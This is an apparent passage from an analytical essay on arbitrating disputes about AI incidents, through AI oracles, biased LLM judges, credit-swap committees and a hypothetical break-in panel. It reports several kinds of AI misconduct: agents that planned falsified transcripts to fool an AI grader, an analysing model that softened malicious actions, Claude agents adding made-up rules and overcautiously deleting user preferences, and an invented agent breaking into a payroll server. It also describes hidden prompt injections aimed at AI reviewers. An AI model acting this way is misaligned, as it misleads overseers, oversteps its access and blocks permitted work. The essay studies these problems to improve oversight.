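Hall's example is the Venezuelan presidential election, on which people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders argued over whether the official result or credible reporting should count. A model wouldn't have known who really won, but traders could have tested it beforehand with invented news reports to see which kind of source it followed. "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," Hall writes. That is a good argument for bets, because traders can allow for a known quirk in the price, but it's much weaker for a capability threshold, where people need the right answer.

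Models are also cheap. Kota's Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), reports that an experimental UMA bot costs about half a cent per question.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind a16z crypto, has invested in Kalshi, OpenAI and Arena, and Hall advises start-ups and blockchain projects. The firm and Hall could both benefit if more markets used AI judges, though readers can check most of the argument without trusting either.

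Using a fixed model as the judge has some practical problems. Developers retire old models, so the model named in a contract about 2030 could be unavailable by then. A model that anyone can download avoids this, but the best models usually run only on their developer's servers. If the contract concerns that developer, an interested party would be operating the arbiter. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the contract has to specify what happens if two runs produce different rulings. And because the model is fixed, a cheat can run it privately thousands of times until he finds an article that changes its ruling.

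### Ninety percent of which questions?

Chainlink, which sells data services to blockchains, tested an AI oracle on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, using only markets with more than $100,000 in trading. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, the company's paper on the test, reports that the system got 89.3% right. According to Kota, it was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency.

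Kota's own test covered 1,189 Kalshi questions. He gave three fairly cheap models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) the same web sources, up to ten per question. The best model got 82.4% right, compared with the 59% it would have got by always answering no. Accuracy exceeded 92% on sports and finance but stayed below 67% on cryptocurrency and companies. Newer models would presumably do better, but a dispute about an AI developer is probably more like the company questions than the sports ones.

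These tests mostly use questions that nobody contested. Researchers have also tried models on Polymarket questions that traders had already disputed. With web access, the models gave the same answer as UMA's voters 89.6% of the time. This is more impressive than 89.3% on ordinary questions, but a model that searches the web after a dispute might find reports of the ruling it is supposed to reproduce. Many disputes are also easy. In 54% of the UMA votes that Liu and colleagues counted, the voters decided only that it was too early to say. If the test had the same mix and the models got all of those right, they agreed with the voters on only about 77% of the rest.

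Agreement with UMA is also not the same as being right. Suppose the voters rule correctly on 90% of disputed yes-or-no questions, and a model agrees with them on 90%. The model's own accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if it disagrees only where the voters are right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where they are wrong. Liu and colleagues think the evidence on Ukraine's mineral deal required a no, but a model that answered no would have been marked wrong.

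Kota's test has a similar limit, because its correct answers are Kalshi's own rulings. Kalshi and Polymarket disagreed about whether Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl, so an answer graded correct against Kalshi's ruling could be graded wrong against Polymarket's.

The models also couldn't predict which questions would end in a dispute, so a market couldn't rely on them to identify in advance the contracts that will need a human judge.

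### Judges that prefer their own answers

Having no money at stake doesn't make a model neutral. Several experiments have found that models used to grade answers favour their own.

A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a "gold judgment", a stand-in for the answer's true quality. Suppose a model gives its own answer 9 points and a rival's answer 7. If the gold judgment of its own answer is 8.5, only half a point of the gap is bias, and the rest reflects a better answer.

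*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each model gives its own medical answers with the rank outside models give them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside models did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

The size of the bias varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in weaker Claude models. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from the same maker. In tasks that combine pictures and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a relatively strong bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a weak one in GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, found no strong sign that its three judges favoured models from their own makers. A tester therefore has to measure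 the bias for each judge and each task.

*Play Favorites* points out that even small biases can change a ranking, because the models' scores are all high and therefore close together. These biases matter less where one answer is plainly wrong.

Preferring certain answers is different from favoring a company. A model might overrate its own essays and still report accurately that its maker broke a safety policy. But its maker could train it to be lenient about such violations, and outsiders would find this difficult to detect.

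### Evidence written to fool the arbiter

Hall concedes that someone could plant stories in the sources a model reads, especially small outlets, and recommends using many different sources. This is harder for AI incidents because the developer's own statement may be the only detailed account in the first days, and news stories based on it are not independent sources.

Evidence can also contain instructions for AI readers, such as a command to rule yes that is hidden from people viewing a web page. A model may follow these instructions because it receives its orders and its evidence as one stream of text and doesn't always keep them apart. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

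The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further and researched ways to falsify their transcripts. Their task was to break into a program by a specified method and retrieve a secret string as proof. They worked out how to generate the string without the break-in, but they believed that a model would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR reports that one agent considered writing a clean log that left out how it had really obtained the string. OpenAI hadn't set up a model to check for cheating, but an arbiter that reads the logs of capable agents still has to allow for the possibility that the agents wrote them with an AI reader in mind.

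### METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's investigators left most of the reading of those transcripts to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only part of it, because even a short extract made little sense without the surrounding record.

They caught some errors late. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The wording of the question also affected the results. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches gave about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other tricks against the scorer.

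More worryingly, Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and gave the code a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second Sol agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

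METR saw no sign that either agent was lying. But it says it "cannot rule out" that Sol lied or deliberately misled it elsewhere, and isn't confident it would have noticed. It also worries that Sol's choice of anecdotes made the attackers' reasoning look too innocent, or made the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

Using another company's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send its agents' private reasoning to a rival's servers. It could have avoided that by running a downloadable model on its own machines, though such a model might have made as many mistakes as Sol. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that people alone couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days. METR's figures for motives and tampering therefore deserve more caution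 than the quotations its staff chose and read themselves.

### Did Claude sabotage a matchmaking app?

In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, the head of the matchmaking company Keeper, publicly accused Anthropic's Claude of sabotaging the company's code. His evidence began with an audit by Gemini 4 Neon, a model from Google, which competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it. The fullest account appeared on Freedom Bunker, which reposted it from the financial blog ZeroHedge.

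According to that account, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference members had listed about looks, unless doing so hurt accuracy. Within two hours, helper agents working for Claude had labelled ethnicity and skin tone as protected traits and set them aside. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay, but hours later another agent deleted them as part of a fix. About 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Someone who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both preferences.

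Kozloski published the code, which names Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, and a test showing a preference being dropped. Any competent programmer with access to Keeper's system could confirm what the code does without having to trust Neon. The dispute is over the words "silently" and "sabotage".

The blogger Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, objected to the word "silently". Claude had told the engineer that the fix would drop those preferences, and there was a line about it in a summary submitted with the code. Kozloski replied that no person had read all the code or requested the rule. Both points can be true. Claude disclosed the change to one person in one place, but it also drafted a message on 19 November telling the lead that every preference was in.

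"Sabotage" requires an intention to do harm, which the audit couldn't establish. Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, so the prompt named both the culprit and the wrongdoing to look for. Neon also summarised the timeline that he later published. Another developer asked Neon to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense" that Claude had added, and Neon classed 142 of 413 changes as "security theater". Without the same audit of code written by people, or by Neon itself, nobody knows how many changes a neutral reviewer would have classed that way.

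Models may also be quick to suspect each other. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage* reports on an Anthropic experiment in which three agents received incompatible versions of one job. All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them.

Some users questioned Claude instead, and one got it to write, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop." In the same reply, Claude said it could neither confirm nor rule out a motive. Drew Breunig, a software founder cited in El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, says that asking a model proves nothing, because a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise whether or not it chose badly.

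Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. This fits the Keeper logs fairly well, since one agent invented a rule and later ones treated it as settled. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it had recently given people a reason to doubt its word. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it secretly weakened the model's help with some research on building advanced AI, then apologised a day later. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the protests. Those limits covered areas such as training infrastructure and chip design, so they don't explain a rule about skin tone in a dating app.

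The general suspicion of AI models also has some basis. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code in experimental scenarios.

A better audit would start with cases where the answer is known. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models that the company had trained to sabotage it, and on harmless ones. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The test was small, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide, but it gives some idea of how often the method wrongly flags a harmless model, which Kozloski's audit didn't. For Keeper, an investigator could also rerun the original task many times, with Claude and other models, and count how often each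 invents a similar rule.

Kozloski has offered to show researchers the logs live on his screen. When Mint published *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, he hadn't released the logs behind his other claim, that Claude had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating members' IQ. That claim rested on Neon's reading and Kozloski's word.

### Panels, spot checks and blinding

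Using several models from different makers helps less than one might expect. If three judges are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that a majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

or about 91%. Kota's three models reached only 83.4% by voting, one percentage point better than the best of them alone. They tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. Letting them debate made things worse. Accuracy fell to about 76%, because models that were confidently wrong talked others out of correct answers.

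However, disagreement among the models is a useful warning that their ruling may be wrong. On the 47% of questions where all three gave the same answer with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, compared with about 71% for their vote on the remaining questions. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people. A market would then need human arbiters for about half its questions, far more than UMA's voters handle now. About 12 of the 559 automatic rulings in his test would still have been wrong.

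Human checks can show how far to trust a panel of AI judges. *CAREBench* compared its three judges with human markers, using a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The panel scored 0.50 when each judge counted equally and 0.55 with the weights the researchers had chosen, both moderate at best. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used alone, was the least stable judge and agreed least with people.

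A random sample works well for finding common errors. If people check 300 rulings and find nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But a sample is likely to miss a single lie about something important. If Sol had misdescribed one of METR's 1,300 transcripts, a check of 100 chosen at random would have had about an 8% chance of including it. People should therefore also check every item the conclusion depends on.

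Blinding, or hiding whose system is being judged, has done little to reduce self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the models' names reduced it by only about 8%. The judges seem to favor answers that resemble their own even when the names are hidden. *Beyond the Surface* identifies writing style as one cause, so rewriting all the answers in a uniform style might help more. Blinding is still worth doing for an audit like Keeper's, where an investigator could easily remove Claude's name from the code and the prompt.

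Testers can also bar a model from judging its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does this but still has to test whether judges favour other models from their own maker. A stricter rule would bar every model whose maker has a product in the comparison, but if the comparison includes all the leading developers, that would exclude the most capable judges.

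## How can a panel be built when every qualified judge has a stake?

If barring everyone with a stake would exclude the best judges, the alternative is to allow people with a stake on the panel and choose them so that their interests do less harm.

Suppose three neutral experts vote on a disputed claim about a developer, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Then add two members who always vote for the developer. The panel now needs only one neutral member to be right when the correct verdict favours the developer, but all three when it doesn't, and the chance of all three being right is 0.8³, or 51.2%.

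| Panel | Right when the truth goes against the developer | Right when the truth favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Three neutral members | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| The same three, plus two who always back the developer | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| The same three, plus one who always backs each side | 89.6% | 89.6% |

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the panel with two loyal members is right about 75% of the time, which is worse than one neutral expert alone. Adding neutral members improves accuracy only slowly. The panel would need nine of them in total to get back above 89.6% when the correct answer goes against the developer. Two members with opposite interests do no damage, because their votes cancel.

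The assumption that members make mistakes independently is strong. If all three neutral members rely on a summary that the developer wrote, they may all be wrong together, and in the extreme case the panel is right only 80% of the time. A member who wants the developer to lose has a reason to look for what the summary omits, which could help in a way the arithmetic doesn't include.

### Banks that rule on their own contracts

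The credit default swap market has relied since 2009 on judges who have a stake in the outcome. A credit default swap works roughly like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the borrower defaults, the seller covers the loss. Many firms buy these swaps from one party and sell them to another, so they need a single answer on whether a default has happened. Otherwise a firm might have to pay out on one contract while the seller of the other refused to pay.

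Five regional Determinations Committees give that answer. Each has ten votes for dealers, mostly banks, and five for investment firms, according to ISDA (2016), the trade body for derivatives. Dealers qualify largely by how much they trade the contracts they judge, so members often have a financial stake in the answer.

Calling a default takes 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15. Four members who want to avoid a payout can therefore block the ruling, but four who want one have to persuade eight others. Even the ten dealers together need the votes of two investment firms. When a vote falls short, as it did over the Portuguese bank Novo Banco, the question goes to three outside reviewers whose decision binds everyone. Blocking a ruling therefore delays the decision and passes it to different judges, who may still call a default.

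Fewer firms now want to serve on the Determinations Committees. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers and three investment firms for most regions. When 11 members vote, a ruling needs nine votes, so any three members can block it, and the three investment firms could do so without any dealer's support.

Members hardly ever split this badly. If 11 members voted independently and each was right 80% of the time, at least nine would be right on only about 62% of questions, and most of the other questions would go to outside review. By April 2024, only four questions had ever gone there. Many questions are easy, which explains part of the difference, but members also talk before they vote and have reasons to avoid disagreeing in public.

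### When did Ardagh default?

A dispute over Ardagh, a maker of glass and metal packaging, shows how much can depend on one ruling. In July 2025 the company announced a plan to exchange its secured bonds for new, lower-ranking debt and its unsecured bonds for shares. Almost two months before the exchange could take effect, investors who had bought default swaps asked the European committee to rule that a default had already occurred. Mondaq's *Restructuring Credit Event After Ardagh* explains that the payout on a swap depends on the price of the borrower's cheapest eligible debt. If that debt trades at 10 cents on the dollar, the seller pays 90 cents. Ardagh's cheapest debt was its unsecured bonds, so the swap buyers wanted a ruling before those bonds were exchanged for shares.

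The committee asked a panel of barristers to decide whether and when Ardagh had defaulted. The Irish Times' *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson’s junk-rated Ardagh* (2026) calls this the second such review in the committee's history, although ISDA's lawyers had counted four across all the committees by 2024. According to Mondaq, the process showed that a default of this kind could happen much earlier than traders had expected.

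The next argument was over which bonds should count towards the payout. The hedge fund Arini, which had sold a lot of protection and would owe more if the lower-ranking bonds counted, told the committee that including them could produce "arbitrary and absurd results". Two rival funds, Tresidor and Laurion, filed replies, and Tresidor accused Arini of "multiple logical non-sequiturs". All three funds argued under their own names, so the committee could allow for their interests, but it could do less about its own members' interests, which other traders couldn't see.

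### What the 2024 review found

ISDA had already paid the law firm Linklaters to examine the committees. The resulting report, ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), found broad consensus that the committees generally reach the right result. It notes that nine of the organisations consulted were committee members and might be expected to hold that view. It describes conflicts of interest as the greatest risk.

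Since 2016 each member firm has had to keep written policies on conflicts of interest, and the people who vote for it, now always lawyers, have to be "sufficiently independent" of its traders. But they may know how much the firm stands to win or lose, and the rules don't stop a trader from lobbying them about the vote. Several members told Linklaters that they followed stricter policies. Regulators supervise the firms, but the committees' secretary doesn't check whether members follow even the minimum rules, and other traders have no way of knowing. Members with a conflict still have to vote, unless the member or an affiliate is the borrower in question.

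Linklaters also heard that members were reluctant to cast a minority vote, because other traders had accused past dissenters of voting to benefit their own trading positions. Outsiders can't easily tell an honest dissenter from a corrupt one, so suspicion of corruption also discourages honest disagreement.

a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* compares the committees with UMA, whose token holders can also vote on contracts they have money in. The committees have a considerable advantage, because their members are named firms that regulators supervise, and four of them acting together can only send a question to somebody else.

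The review proposed adding up to three independent members, such as retired judges, and letting a simple majority refer hard questions to an independent panel before any vote. Some of the people Linklaters consulted feared that market specialists would bamboozle the independents, and others feared that the specialists would defer to them. Linklaters preferred three independents partly because it thought three could block a ruling together. But on the committee it recommended, with eight dealers, four investment firms and three independents, blocking a ruling would take four votes, because the other 12 members make up exactly the 80% needed to pass one.

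The market supported independent members when ISDA consulted it later that year but, according to the law firm Ashurst, rejected outside audits of members' conflict policies. In July 2025 the committees voted to create a separate body to write their rules. ISDA's *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025) says this body can't take part in rulings. Most of its seats also went to dealers and investment firms. ISDA (2026) then announced that S&P Global, which also has a seat on that body, would take over the committees' administration. Simon Firth, the lawyer who led the review, has said regulators want the panels "completely independent", according to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025). The reforms have so far changed who writes the rules and who administers the committees, but the April 2026 list of voting members still contained no independents.

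Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would have the committees publish detailed reasons for their rulings. Dissenting views would be left out unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them, so a single member of the majority could keep a dissent private. The draft would also let committee members, including those with money on the outcome, change some rules during a live case by an 80% vote, usually after a week of public comment. One permitted ground for a change, the "general interest of the market", is very broad.

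### Arbitrators whom the parties choose

In commercial arbitration, each party typically appoints one arbitrator openly, and an independent authority appoints a third to chair the tribunal, according to *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*. All three are supposed to be neutral, but practitioners agree that arbitrators appointed by a party often lean towards that party.

Arbitrators may favour the party that appointed them because parties choose people who already agree with them, or because being appointed makes a neutral person more sympathetic. Past cases can't separate the two explanations, since parties don't choose at random. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated them with survey experiments on arbitration professionals around the world. They randomly assigned some to be told that a particular party had appointed them, and others to a blind appointment,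 which didn't reveal who had chosen them. Because assignment was random, the arbitrators' earlier opinions couldn't explain a consistent difference between the groups. Professional arbitrators favoured the party they were told had appointed them. No real money or reputation depended on their answers, so the study is better evidence that this bias exists than of its size in a real case.

Blind appointments would deal with panelists' bias toward the party that chose them, but they wouldn't stop a party from nominating somebody who already agrees with it. In a field as small as AI evaluation, nominees might also guess who had picked them.

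Moderate bias matters little if each side appoints one arbitrator and their biases run in opposite directions. Suppose each appointee is right 90% of the time when the truth favours their side and 60% when it doesn't, while the chair is right 80% of the time. The tribunal is then right 87.6% of the time, two points below a tribunal of three neutral members as accurate as the chair. If the developer had appointed both arbitrators, the tribunal would be right 74.4% of the time when the truth went against the developer. If each side appoints one and both always vote for their own side, the chair decides alone and is right 80% of the time, but has heard from two well-informed opponents.

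### Choosing between two offers

Arbitrators can also do damage by splitting the difference. A party that expects this will make an extreme demand to move the midpoint in its favour. Final-offer arbitration rules out a compromise because each party submits a single figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Major League Baseball has settled players' salary disputes this way since the 1970s.

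Henry Farber, an economist, showed in 1980 how far apart the offers should be. Each party guesses what the arbitrator will think is fair. If those guesses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and neither party minds risk, the offers will sit on either side of the middle of that distribution, with a gap of

σ × √(2π), or about 2.5σ

Suppose a victim wants compensation from a developer, and both expect the arbitrator to favour about $1.5 million, with a standard deviation of $400,000. The developer should offer about $1 million and the victim should ask for about $2 million. Clearer evidence reduces the standard deviation, which brings the offers closer together and makes a settlement easier.

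The method doesn't remove an arbitrator's bias. If both parties know that he leans towards the developer by $200,000, both will lower their figures by $200,000, and the award will be lower by the same amount. The method also works better for disputes over money than for disputes over facts. An arbitrator who has to choose between two accounts of an incident may have to endorse a false one, so a panel that rules on facts should be free to reject both.

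### Agreeing on the test first

Opponents can sometimes agree in advance on what evidence would settle their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called such research adversarial collaboration. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had opposite findings on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. They designed joint experiments, with their colleague Edwin Locke as referee, and traced most of the difference to their instructions. Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them.

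This worked partly because the disagreement was narrow and an experiment could test it. The method would do little for two people who disagree about whether AI will escape human control this century, because no experiment they could run now would settle the question. The method is much better suited to testing whether an agent would have broken into a server without a particular sentence in its prompt.

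### An invented break-in

Suppose Larkspur, an AI developer, leaves an agent running overnight in an internal test, prompting it to recover a lost file and to "use whatever access you need". The agent finds a password on a public website, enters a server belonging to Pennant, a payroll company, and copies the records of 4,000 people. Under its safety policy, Larkspur must suspend any model that breaks into an outside system without instruction. Pennant wants compensation and wants the model suspended. Larkspur replies that the prompt was an instruction, so the fault lies with the engineer who wrote it. The engineer says nobody could reasonably read the prompt that way.

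Pennant and Larkspur agree to a panel. Before it sees any evidence, they define "without instruction" to mean that nobody told the agent to enter Pennant's server or authorised it to enter outside systems in general.

The panel has five members. Each company openly nominates one. These nominees know what to look for, and their interests roughly cancel out. A retired judge with no stake in AI takes the chair. After each company has struck two names from a standing list of engineers, the last two members are drawn from it by lot, as Gujarat drew its pollution auditors. Larkspur might object that most people on the list are safety researchers who expect models to misbehave, and Pennant that most have worked for developers. Both could be right, so the list needs people from other fields, such as computer forensics.

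**Declared interests.** Members publish their shareholdings, bets, recent employers and job applications, along with any public predictions they have made about rogue agents. The two engineers and the chair must leave if they would make money from a particular answer, but not because they hold an opinion. Unlike the Determinations Committees, the panel lets members step aside and keeps substitutes ready. Some good candidates will refuse to serve because they don't want to publish their finances.

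**Access to the logs.** Determinations Committees can use only information that is public or that they can publish, so a real default may go unproven. A panel with the same rule could rarely settle an AI incident. In its February minutes, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) considered letting members read private loan documents under confidentiality agreements, but worried that they would learn things other traders couldn't. Linklaters had earlier discussed the simpler idea of having an organisation, such as a law firm, read the documents and confirm the answer. It thought this was possible in principle, but that the main difficulty would be relying on one organisation whose findings nobody could challenge. It left the question to a wider review.

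All five members of the invented panel therefore read the same logs, either at Larkspur or from a copy in escrow, and sign an agreement not to trade on them. Pennant's nominee can then challenge Larkspur's reading. If Larkspur refuses to admit him, Pennant could nominate someone whom Larkspur trusts with secrets but who has no obligations to it.

The panel also asks for reruns. Larkspur restarts the agent 200 times from the moment before it found the password, and another 200 times with the disputed sentence removed. Before the reruns, Larkspur predicts that the break-ins will almost stop without the sentence, and Pennant predicts that they will continue. The agent breaks in 60% of the time with the sentence and 45% without it. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 10, so the sentence probably made break-ins more likely, but they were still common without it. This supports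 Pennant, although it can't show what would have happened in the original run without the sentence.

**Burden of proof.** Pennant can show that the traffic came from Larkspur's computers, but not what Larkspur told the agent, so it should have to prove only the connection. Larkspur should then have to prove that somebody gave the instruction, since it has the records. Larkspur will probably resist this, because it would lose if its records were incomplete through bad luck.

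The panel also needs to know how sure it has to be. Under the Determinations Committees' rules, members only have to act in a "commercially reasonable manner", and Linklaters recommended asking whether a fact is more likely than not. That standard is sensible for compensation, but a precaution should need less evidence and an accusation against a person should need more. If the panel puts the chance that the agent acted without instruction at 70%, that is enough for Pennant to be paid and for Larkspur to suspend the model. The remaining 30% chance that the engineer ordered the break-in is far too low to justify dismissal. The panel should publish the probability as well as the ruling, so that others can apply it to their own decisions.

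A supermajority would make mistakes rarer, but would often prevent a ruling. Suppose each nominee votes for his own side and the other three members are each right 80% of the time:

| Votes needed | Right ruling | Wrong ruling | No ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 48% |

The Determinations Committees can require a supermajority because outside reviewers can decide a question when the vote falls short. The invented panel uses a simple majority and allows an appeal.

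The panel publishes its reasons, with the confidential parts in an annex that any appeal panel can read. Dissenters publish theirs too, under their names. This exposes them to the criticism that members of the Determinations Committees fear, and some experts will refuse to serve unless the companies agree to cover their legal costs. But names help readers decide how much weight to give a dissent. If the only dissenter is Larkspur's nominee, readers can discount his opinion somewhat. They would learn much more from a dissent by one of the engineers drawn by lot.

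**Appeal.** The losing side can appeal within two weeks if a member hid an interest, the panel ignored important evidence, or new evidence appears. Three people who had no part in the original ruling hear the appeal. The Governance Committee's minutes describe the Determinations Committees' outside reviews as expensive and adversarial, with opposing camps and long submissions. Members discussed giving reviewers a set of agreed facts instead. The invented panel could likewise have both companies sign a list of undisputed facts at the start. The winner would prefer no appeal, particularly if Larkspur can delay payment until the appeal is decided.

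Suppose the prompt had been missing from the logs, and the engineer and his manager remembered it differently. The panel should then be able to rule that the answer "cannot be determined" and name the record that would have settled it. Linklaters proposed a similar "not proven" ruling for the Determinations Committees. It would bind the market for the time being, but anyone could reopen the question with new public evidence. A panel shouldn't rule "cannot be determined" just because its members disagree or fear criticism.

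The parties should also agree beforehand on what follows from an undetermined ruling. If nothing followed, Larkspur would gain by losing its own logs. Larkspur should therefore pay compensation and suspend the model if it failed to keep the records it promised, and Pennant should lose its claim if it wiped the server. If neither was at fault, Larkspur could suspend the model for a fixed period of further testing without paying compensation. Anyone running a market on the question would also need a rule for this outcome, such as returning everybody's money, though traders who expected to win will object.

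The costs below are also invented, and assume that everyone on either panel earns $4,000 a day.

| Step | Cost | Most likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | $10,000 and two weeks | The company that thinks the list favours the other |
| Declared interests | $20,000 for checks, and the loss of some good candidates | Experts with private investments |
| Reading the logs | $300,000 for five people over 15 days, plus Larkspur's staff time | Larkspur, and customers whose data is in the logs |
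| Reruns | $100,000 in computing | Larkspur, especially if it has retired the model |
| Burden of proof | Nothing to write down, but possibly an undeserved loss for Larkspur | Larkspur and its insurer |
| Reasons and dissent | $80,000 for four days' writing each | Panel members who fear lawsuits |
| Appeal | $96,000 for three people over eight days, and a month's delay | The winner |
| "Cannot be determined" | No extra fee, but a longer wait for an answer | Pennant, and traders who expected to win |

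The total is about $600,000, which is reasonable for a claim of $1.5 million but far too much for a dispute over a defaced web page. A single expert could decide small cases, and the full panel could hear more important ones.

Larkspur appears in the last column more often than anyone else, and it could refuse the whole procedure once it knew the facts were against it. The Determinations Committees avoid this problem because anyone who trades a swap on standard terms accepts their rulings before knowing which side they will favour. A developer could make a similar promise to its customers and insurers. But Pennant had no contract with Larkspur before the break-in, so it would need either a public promise that strangers could enforce or a law requiring Larkspur to take part.
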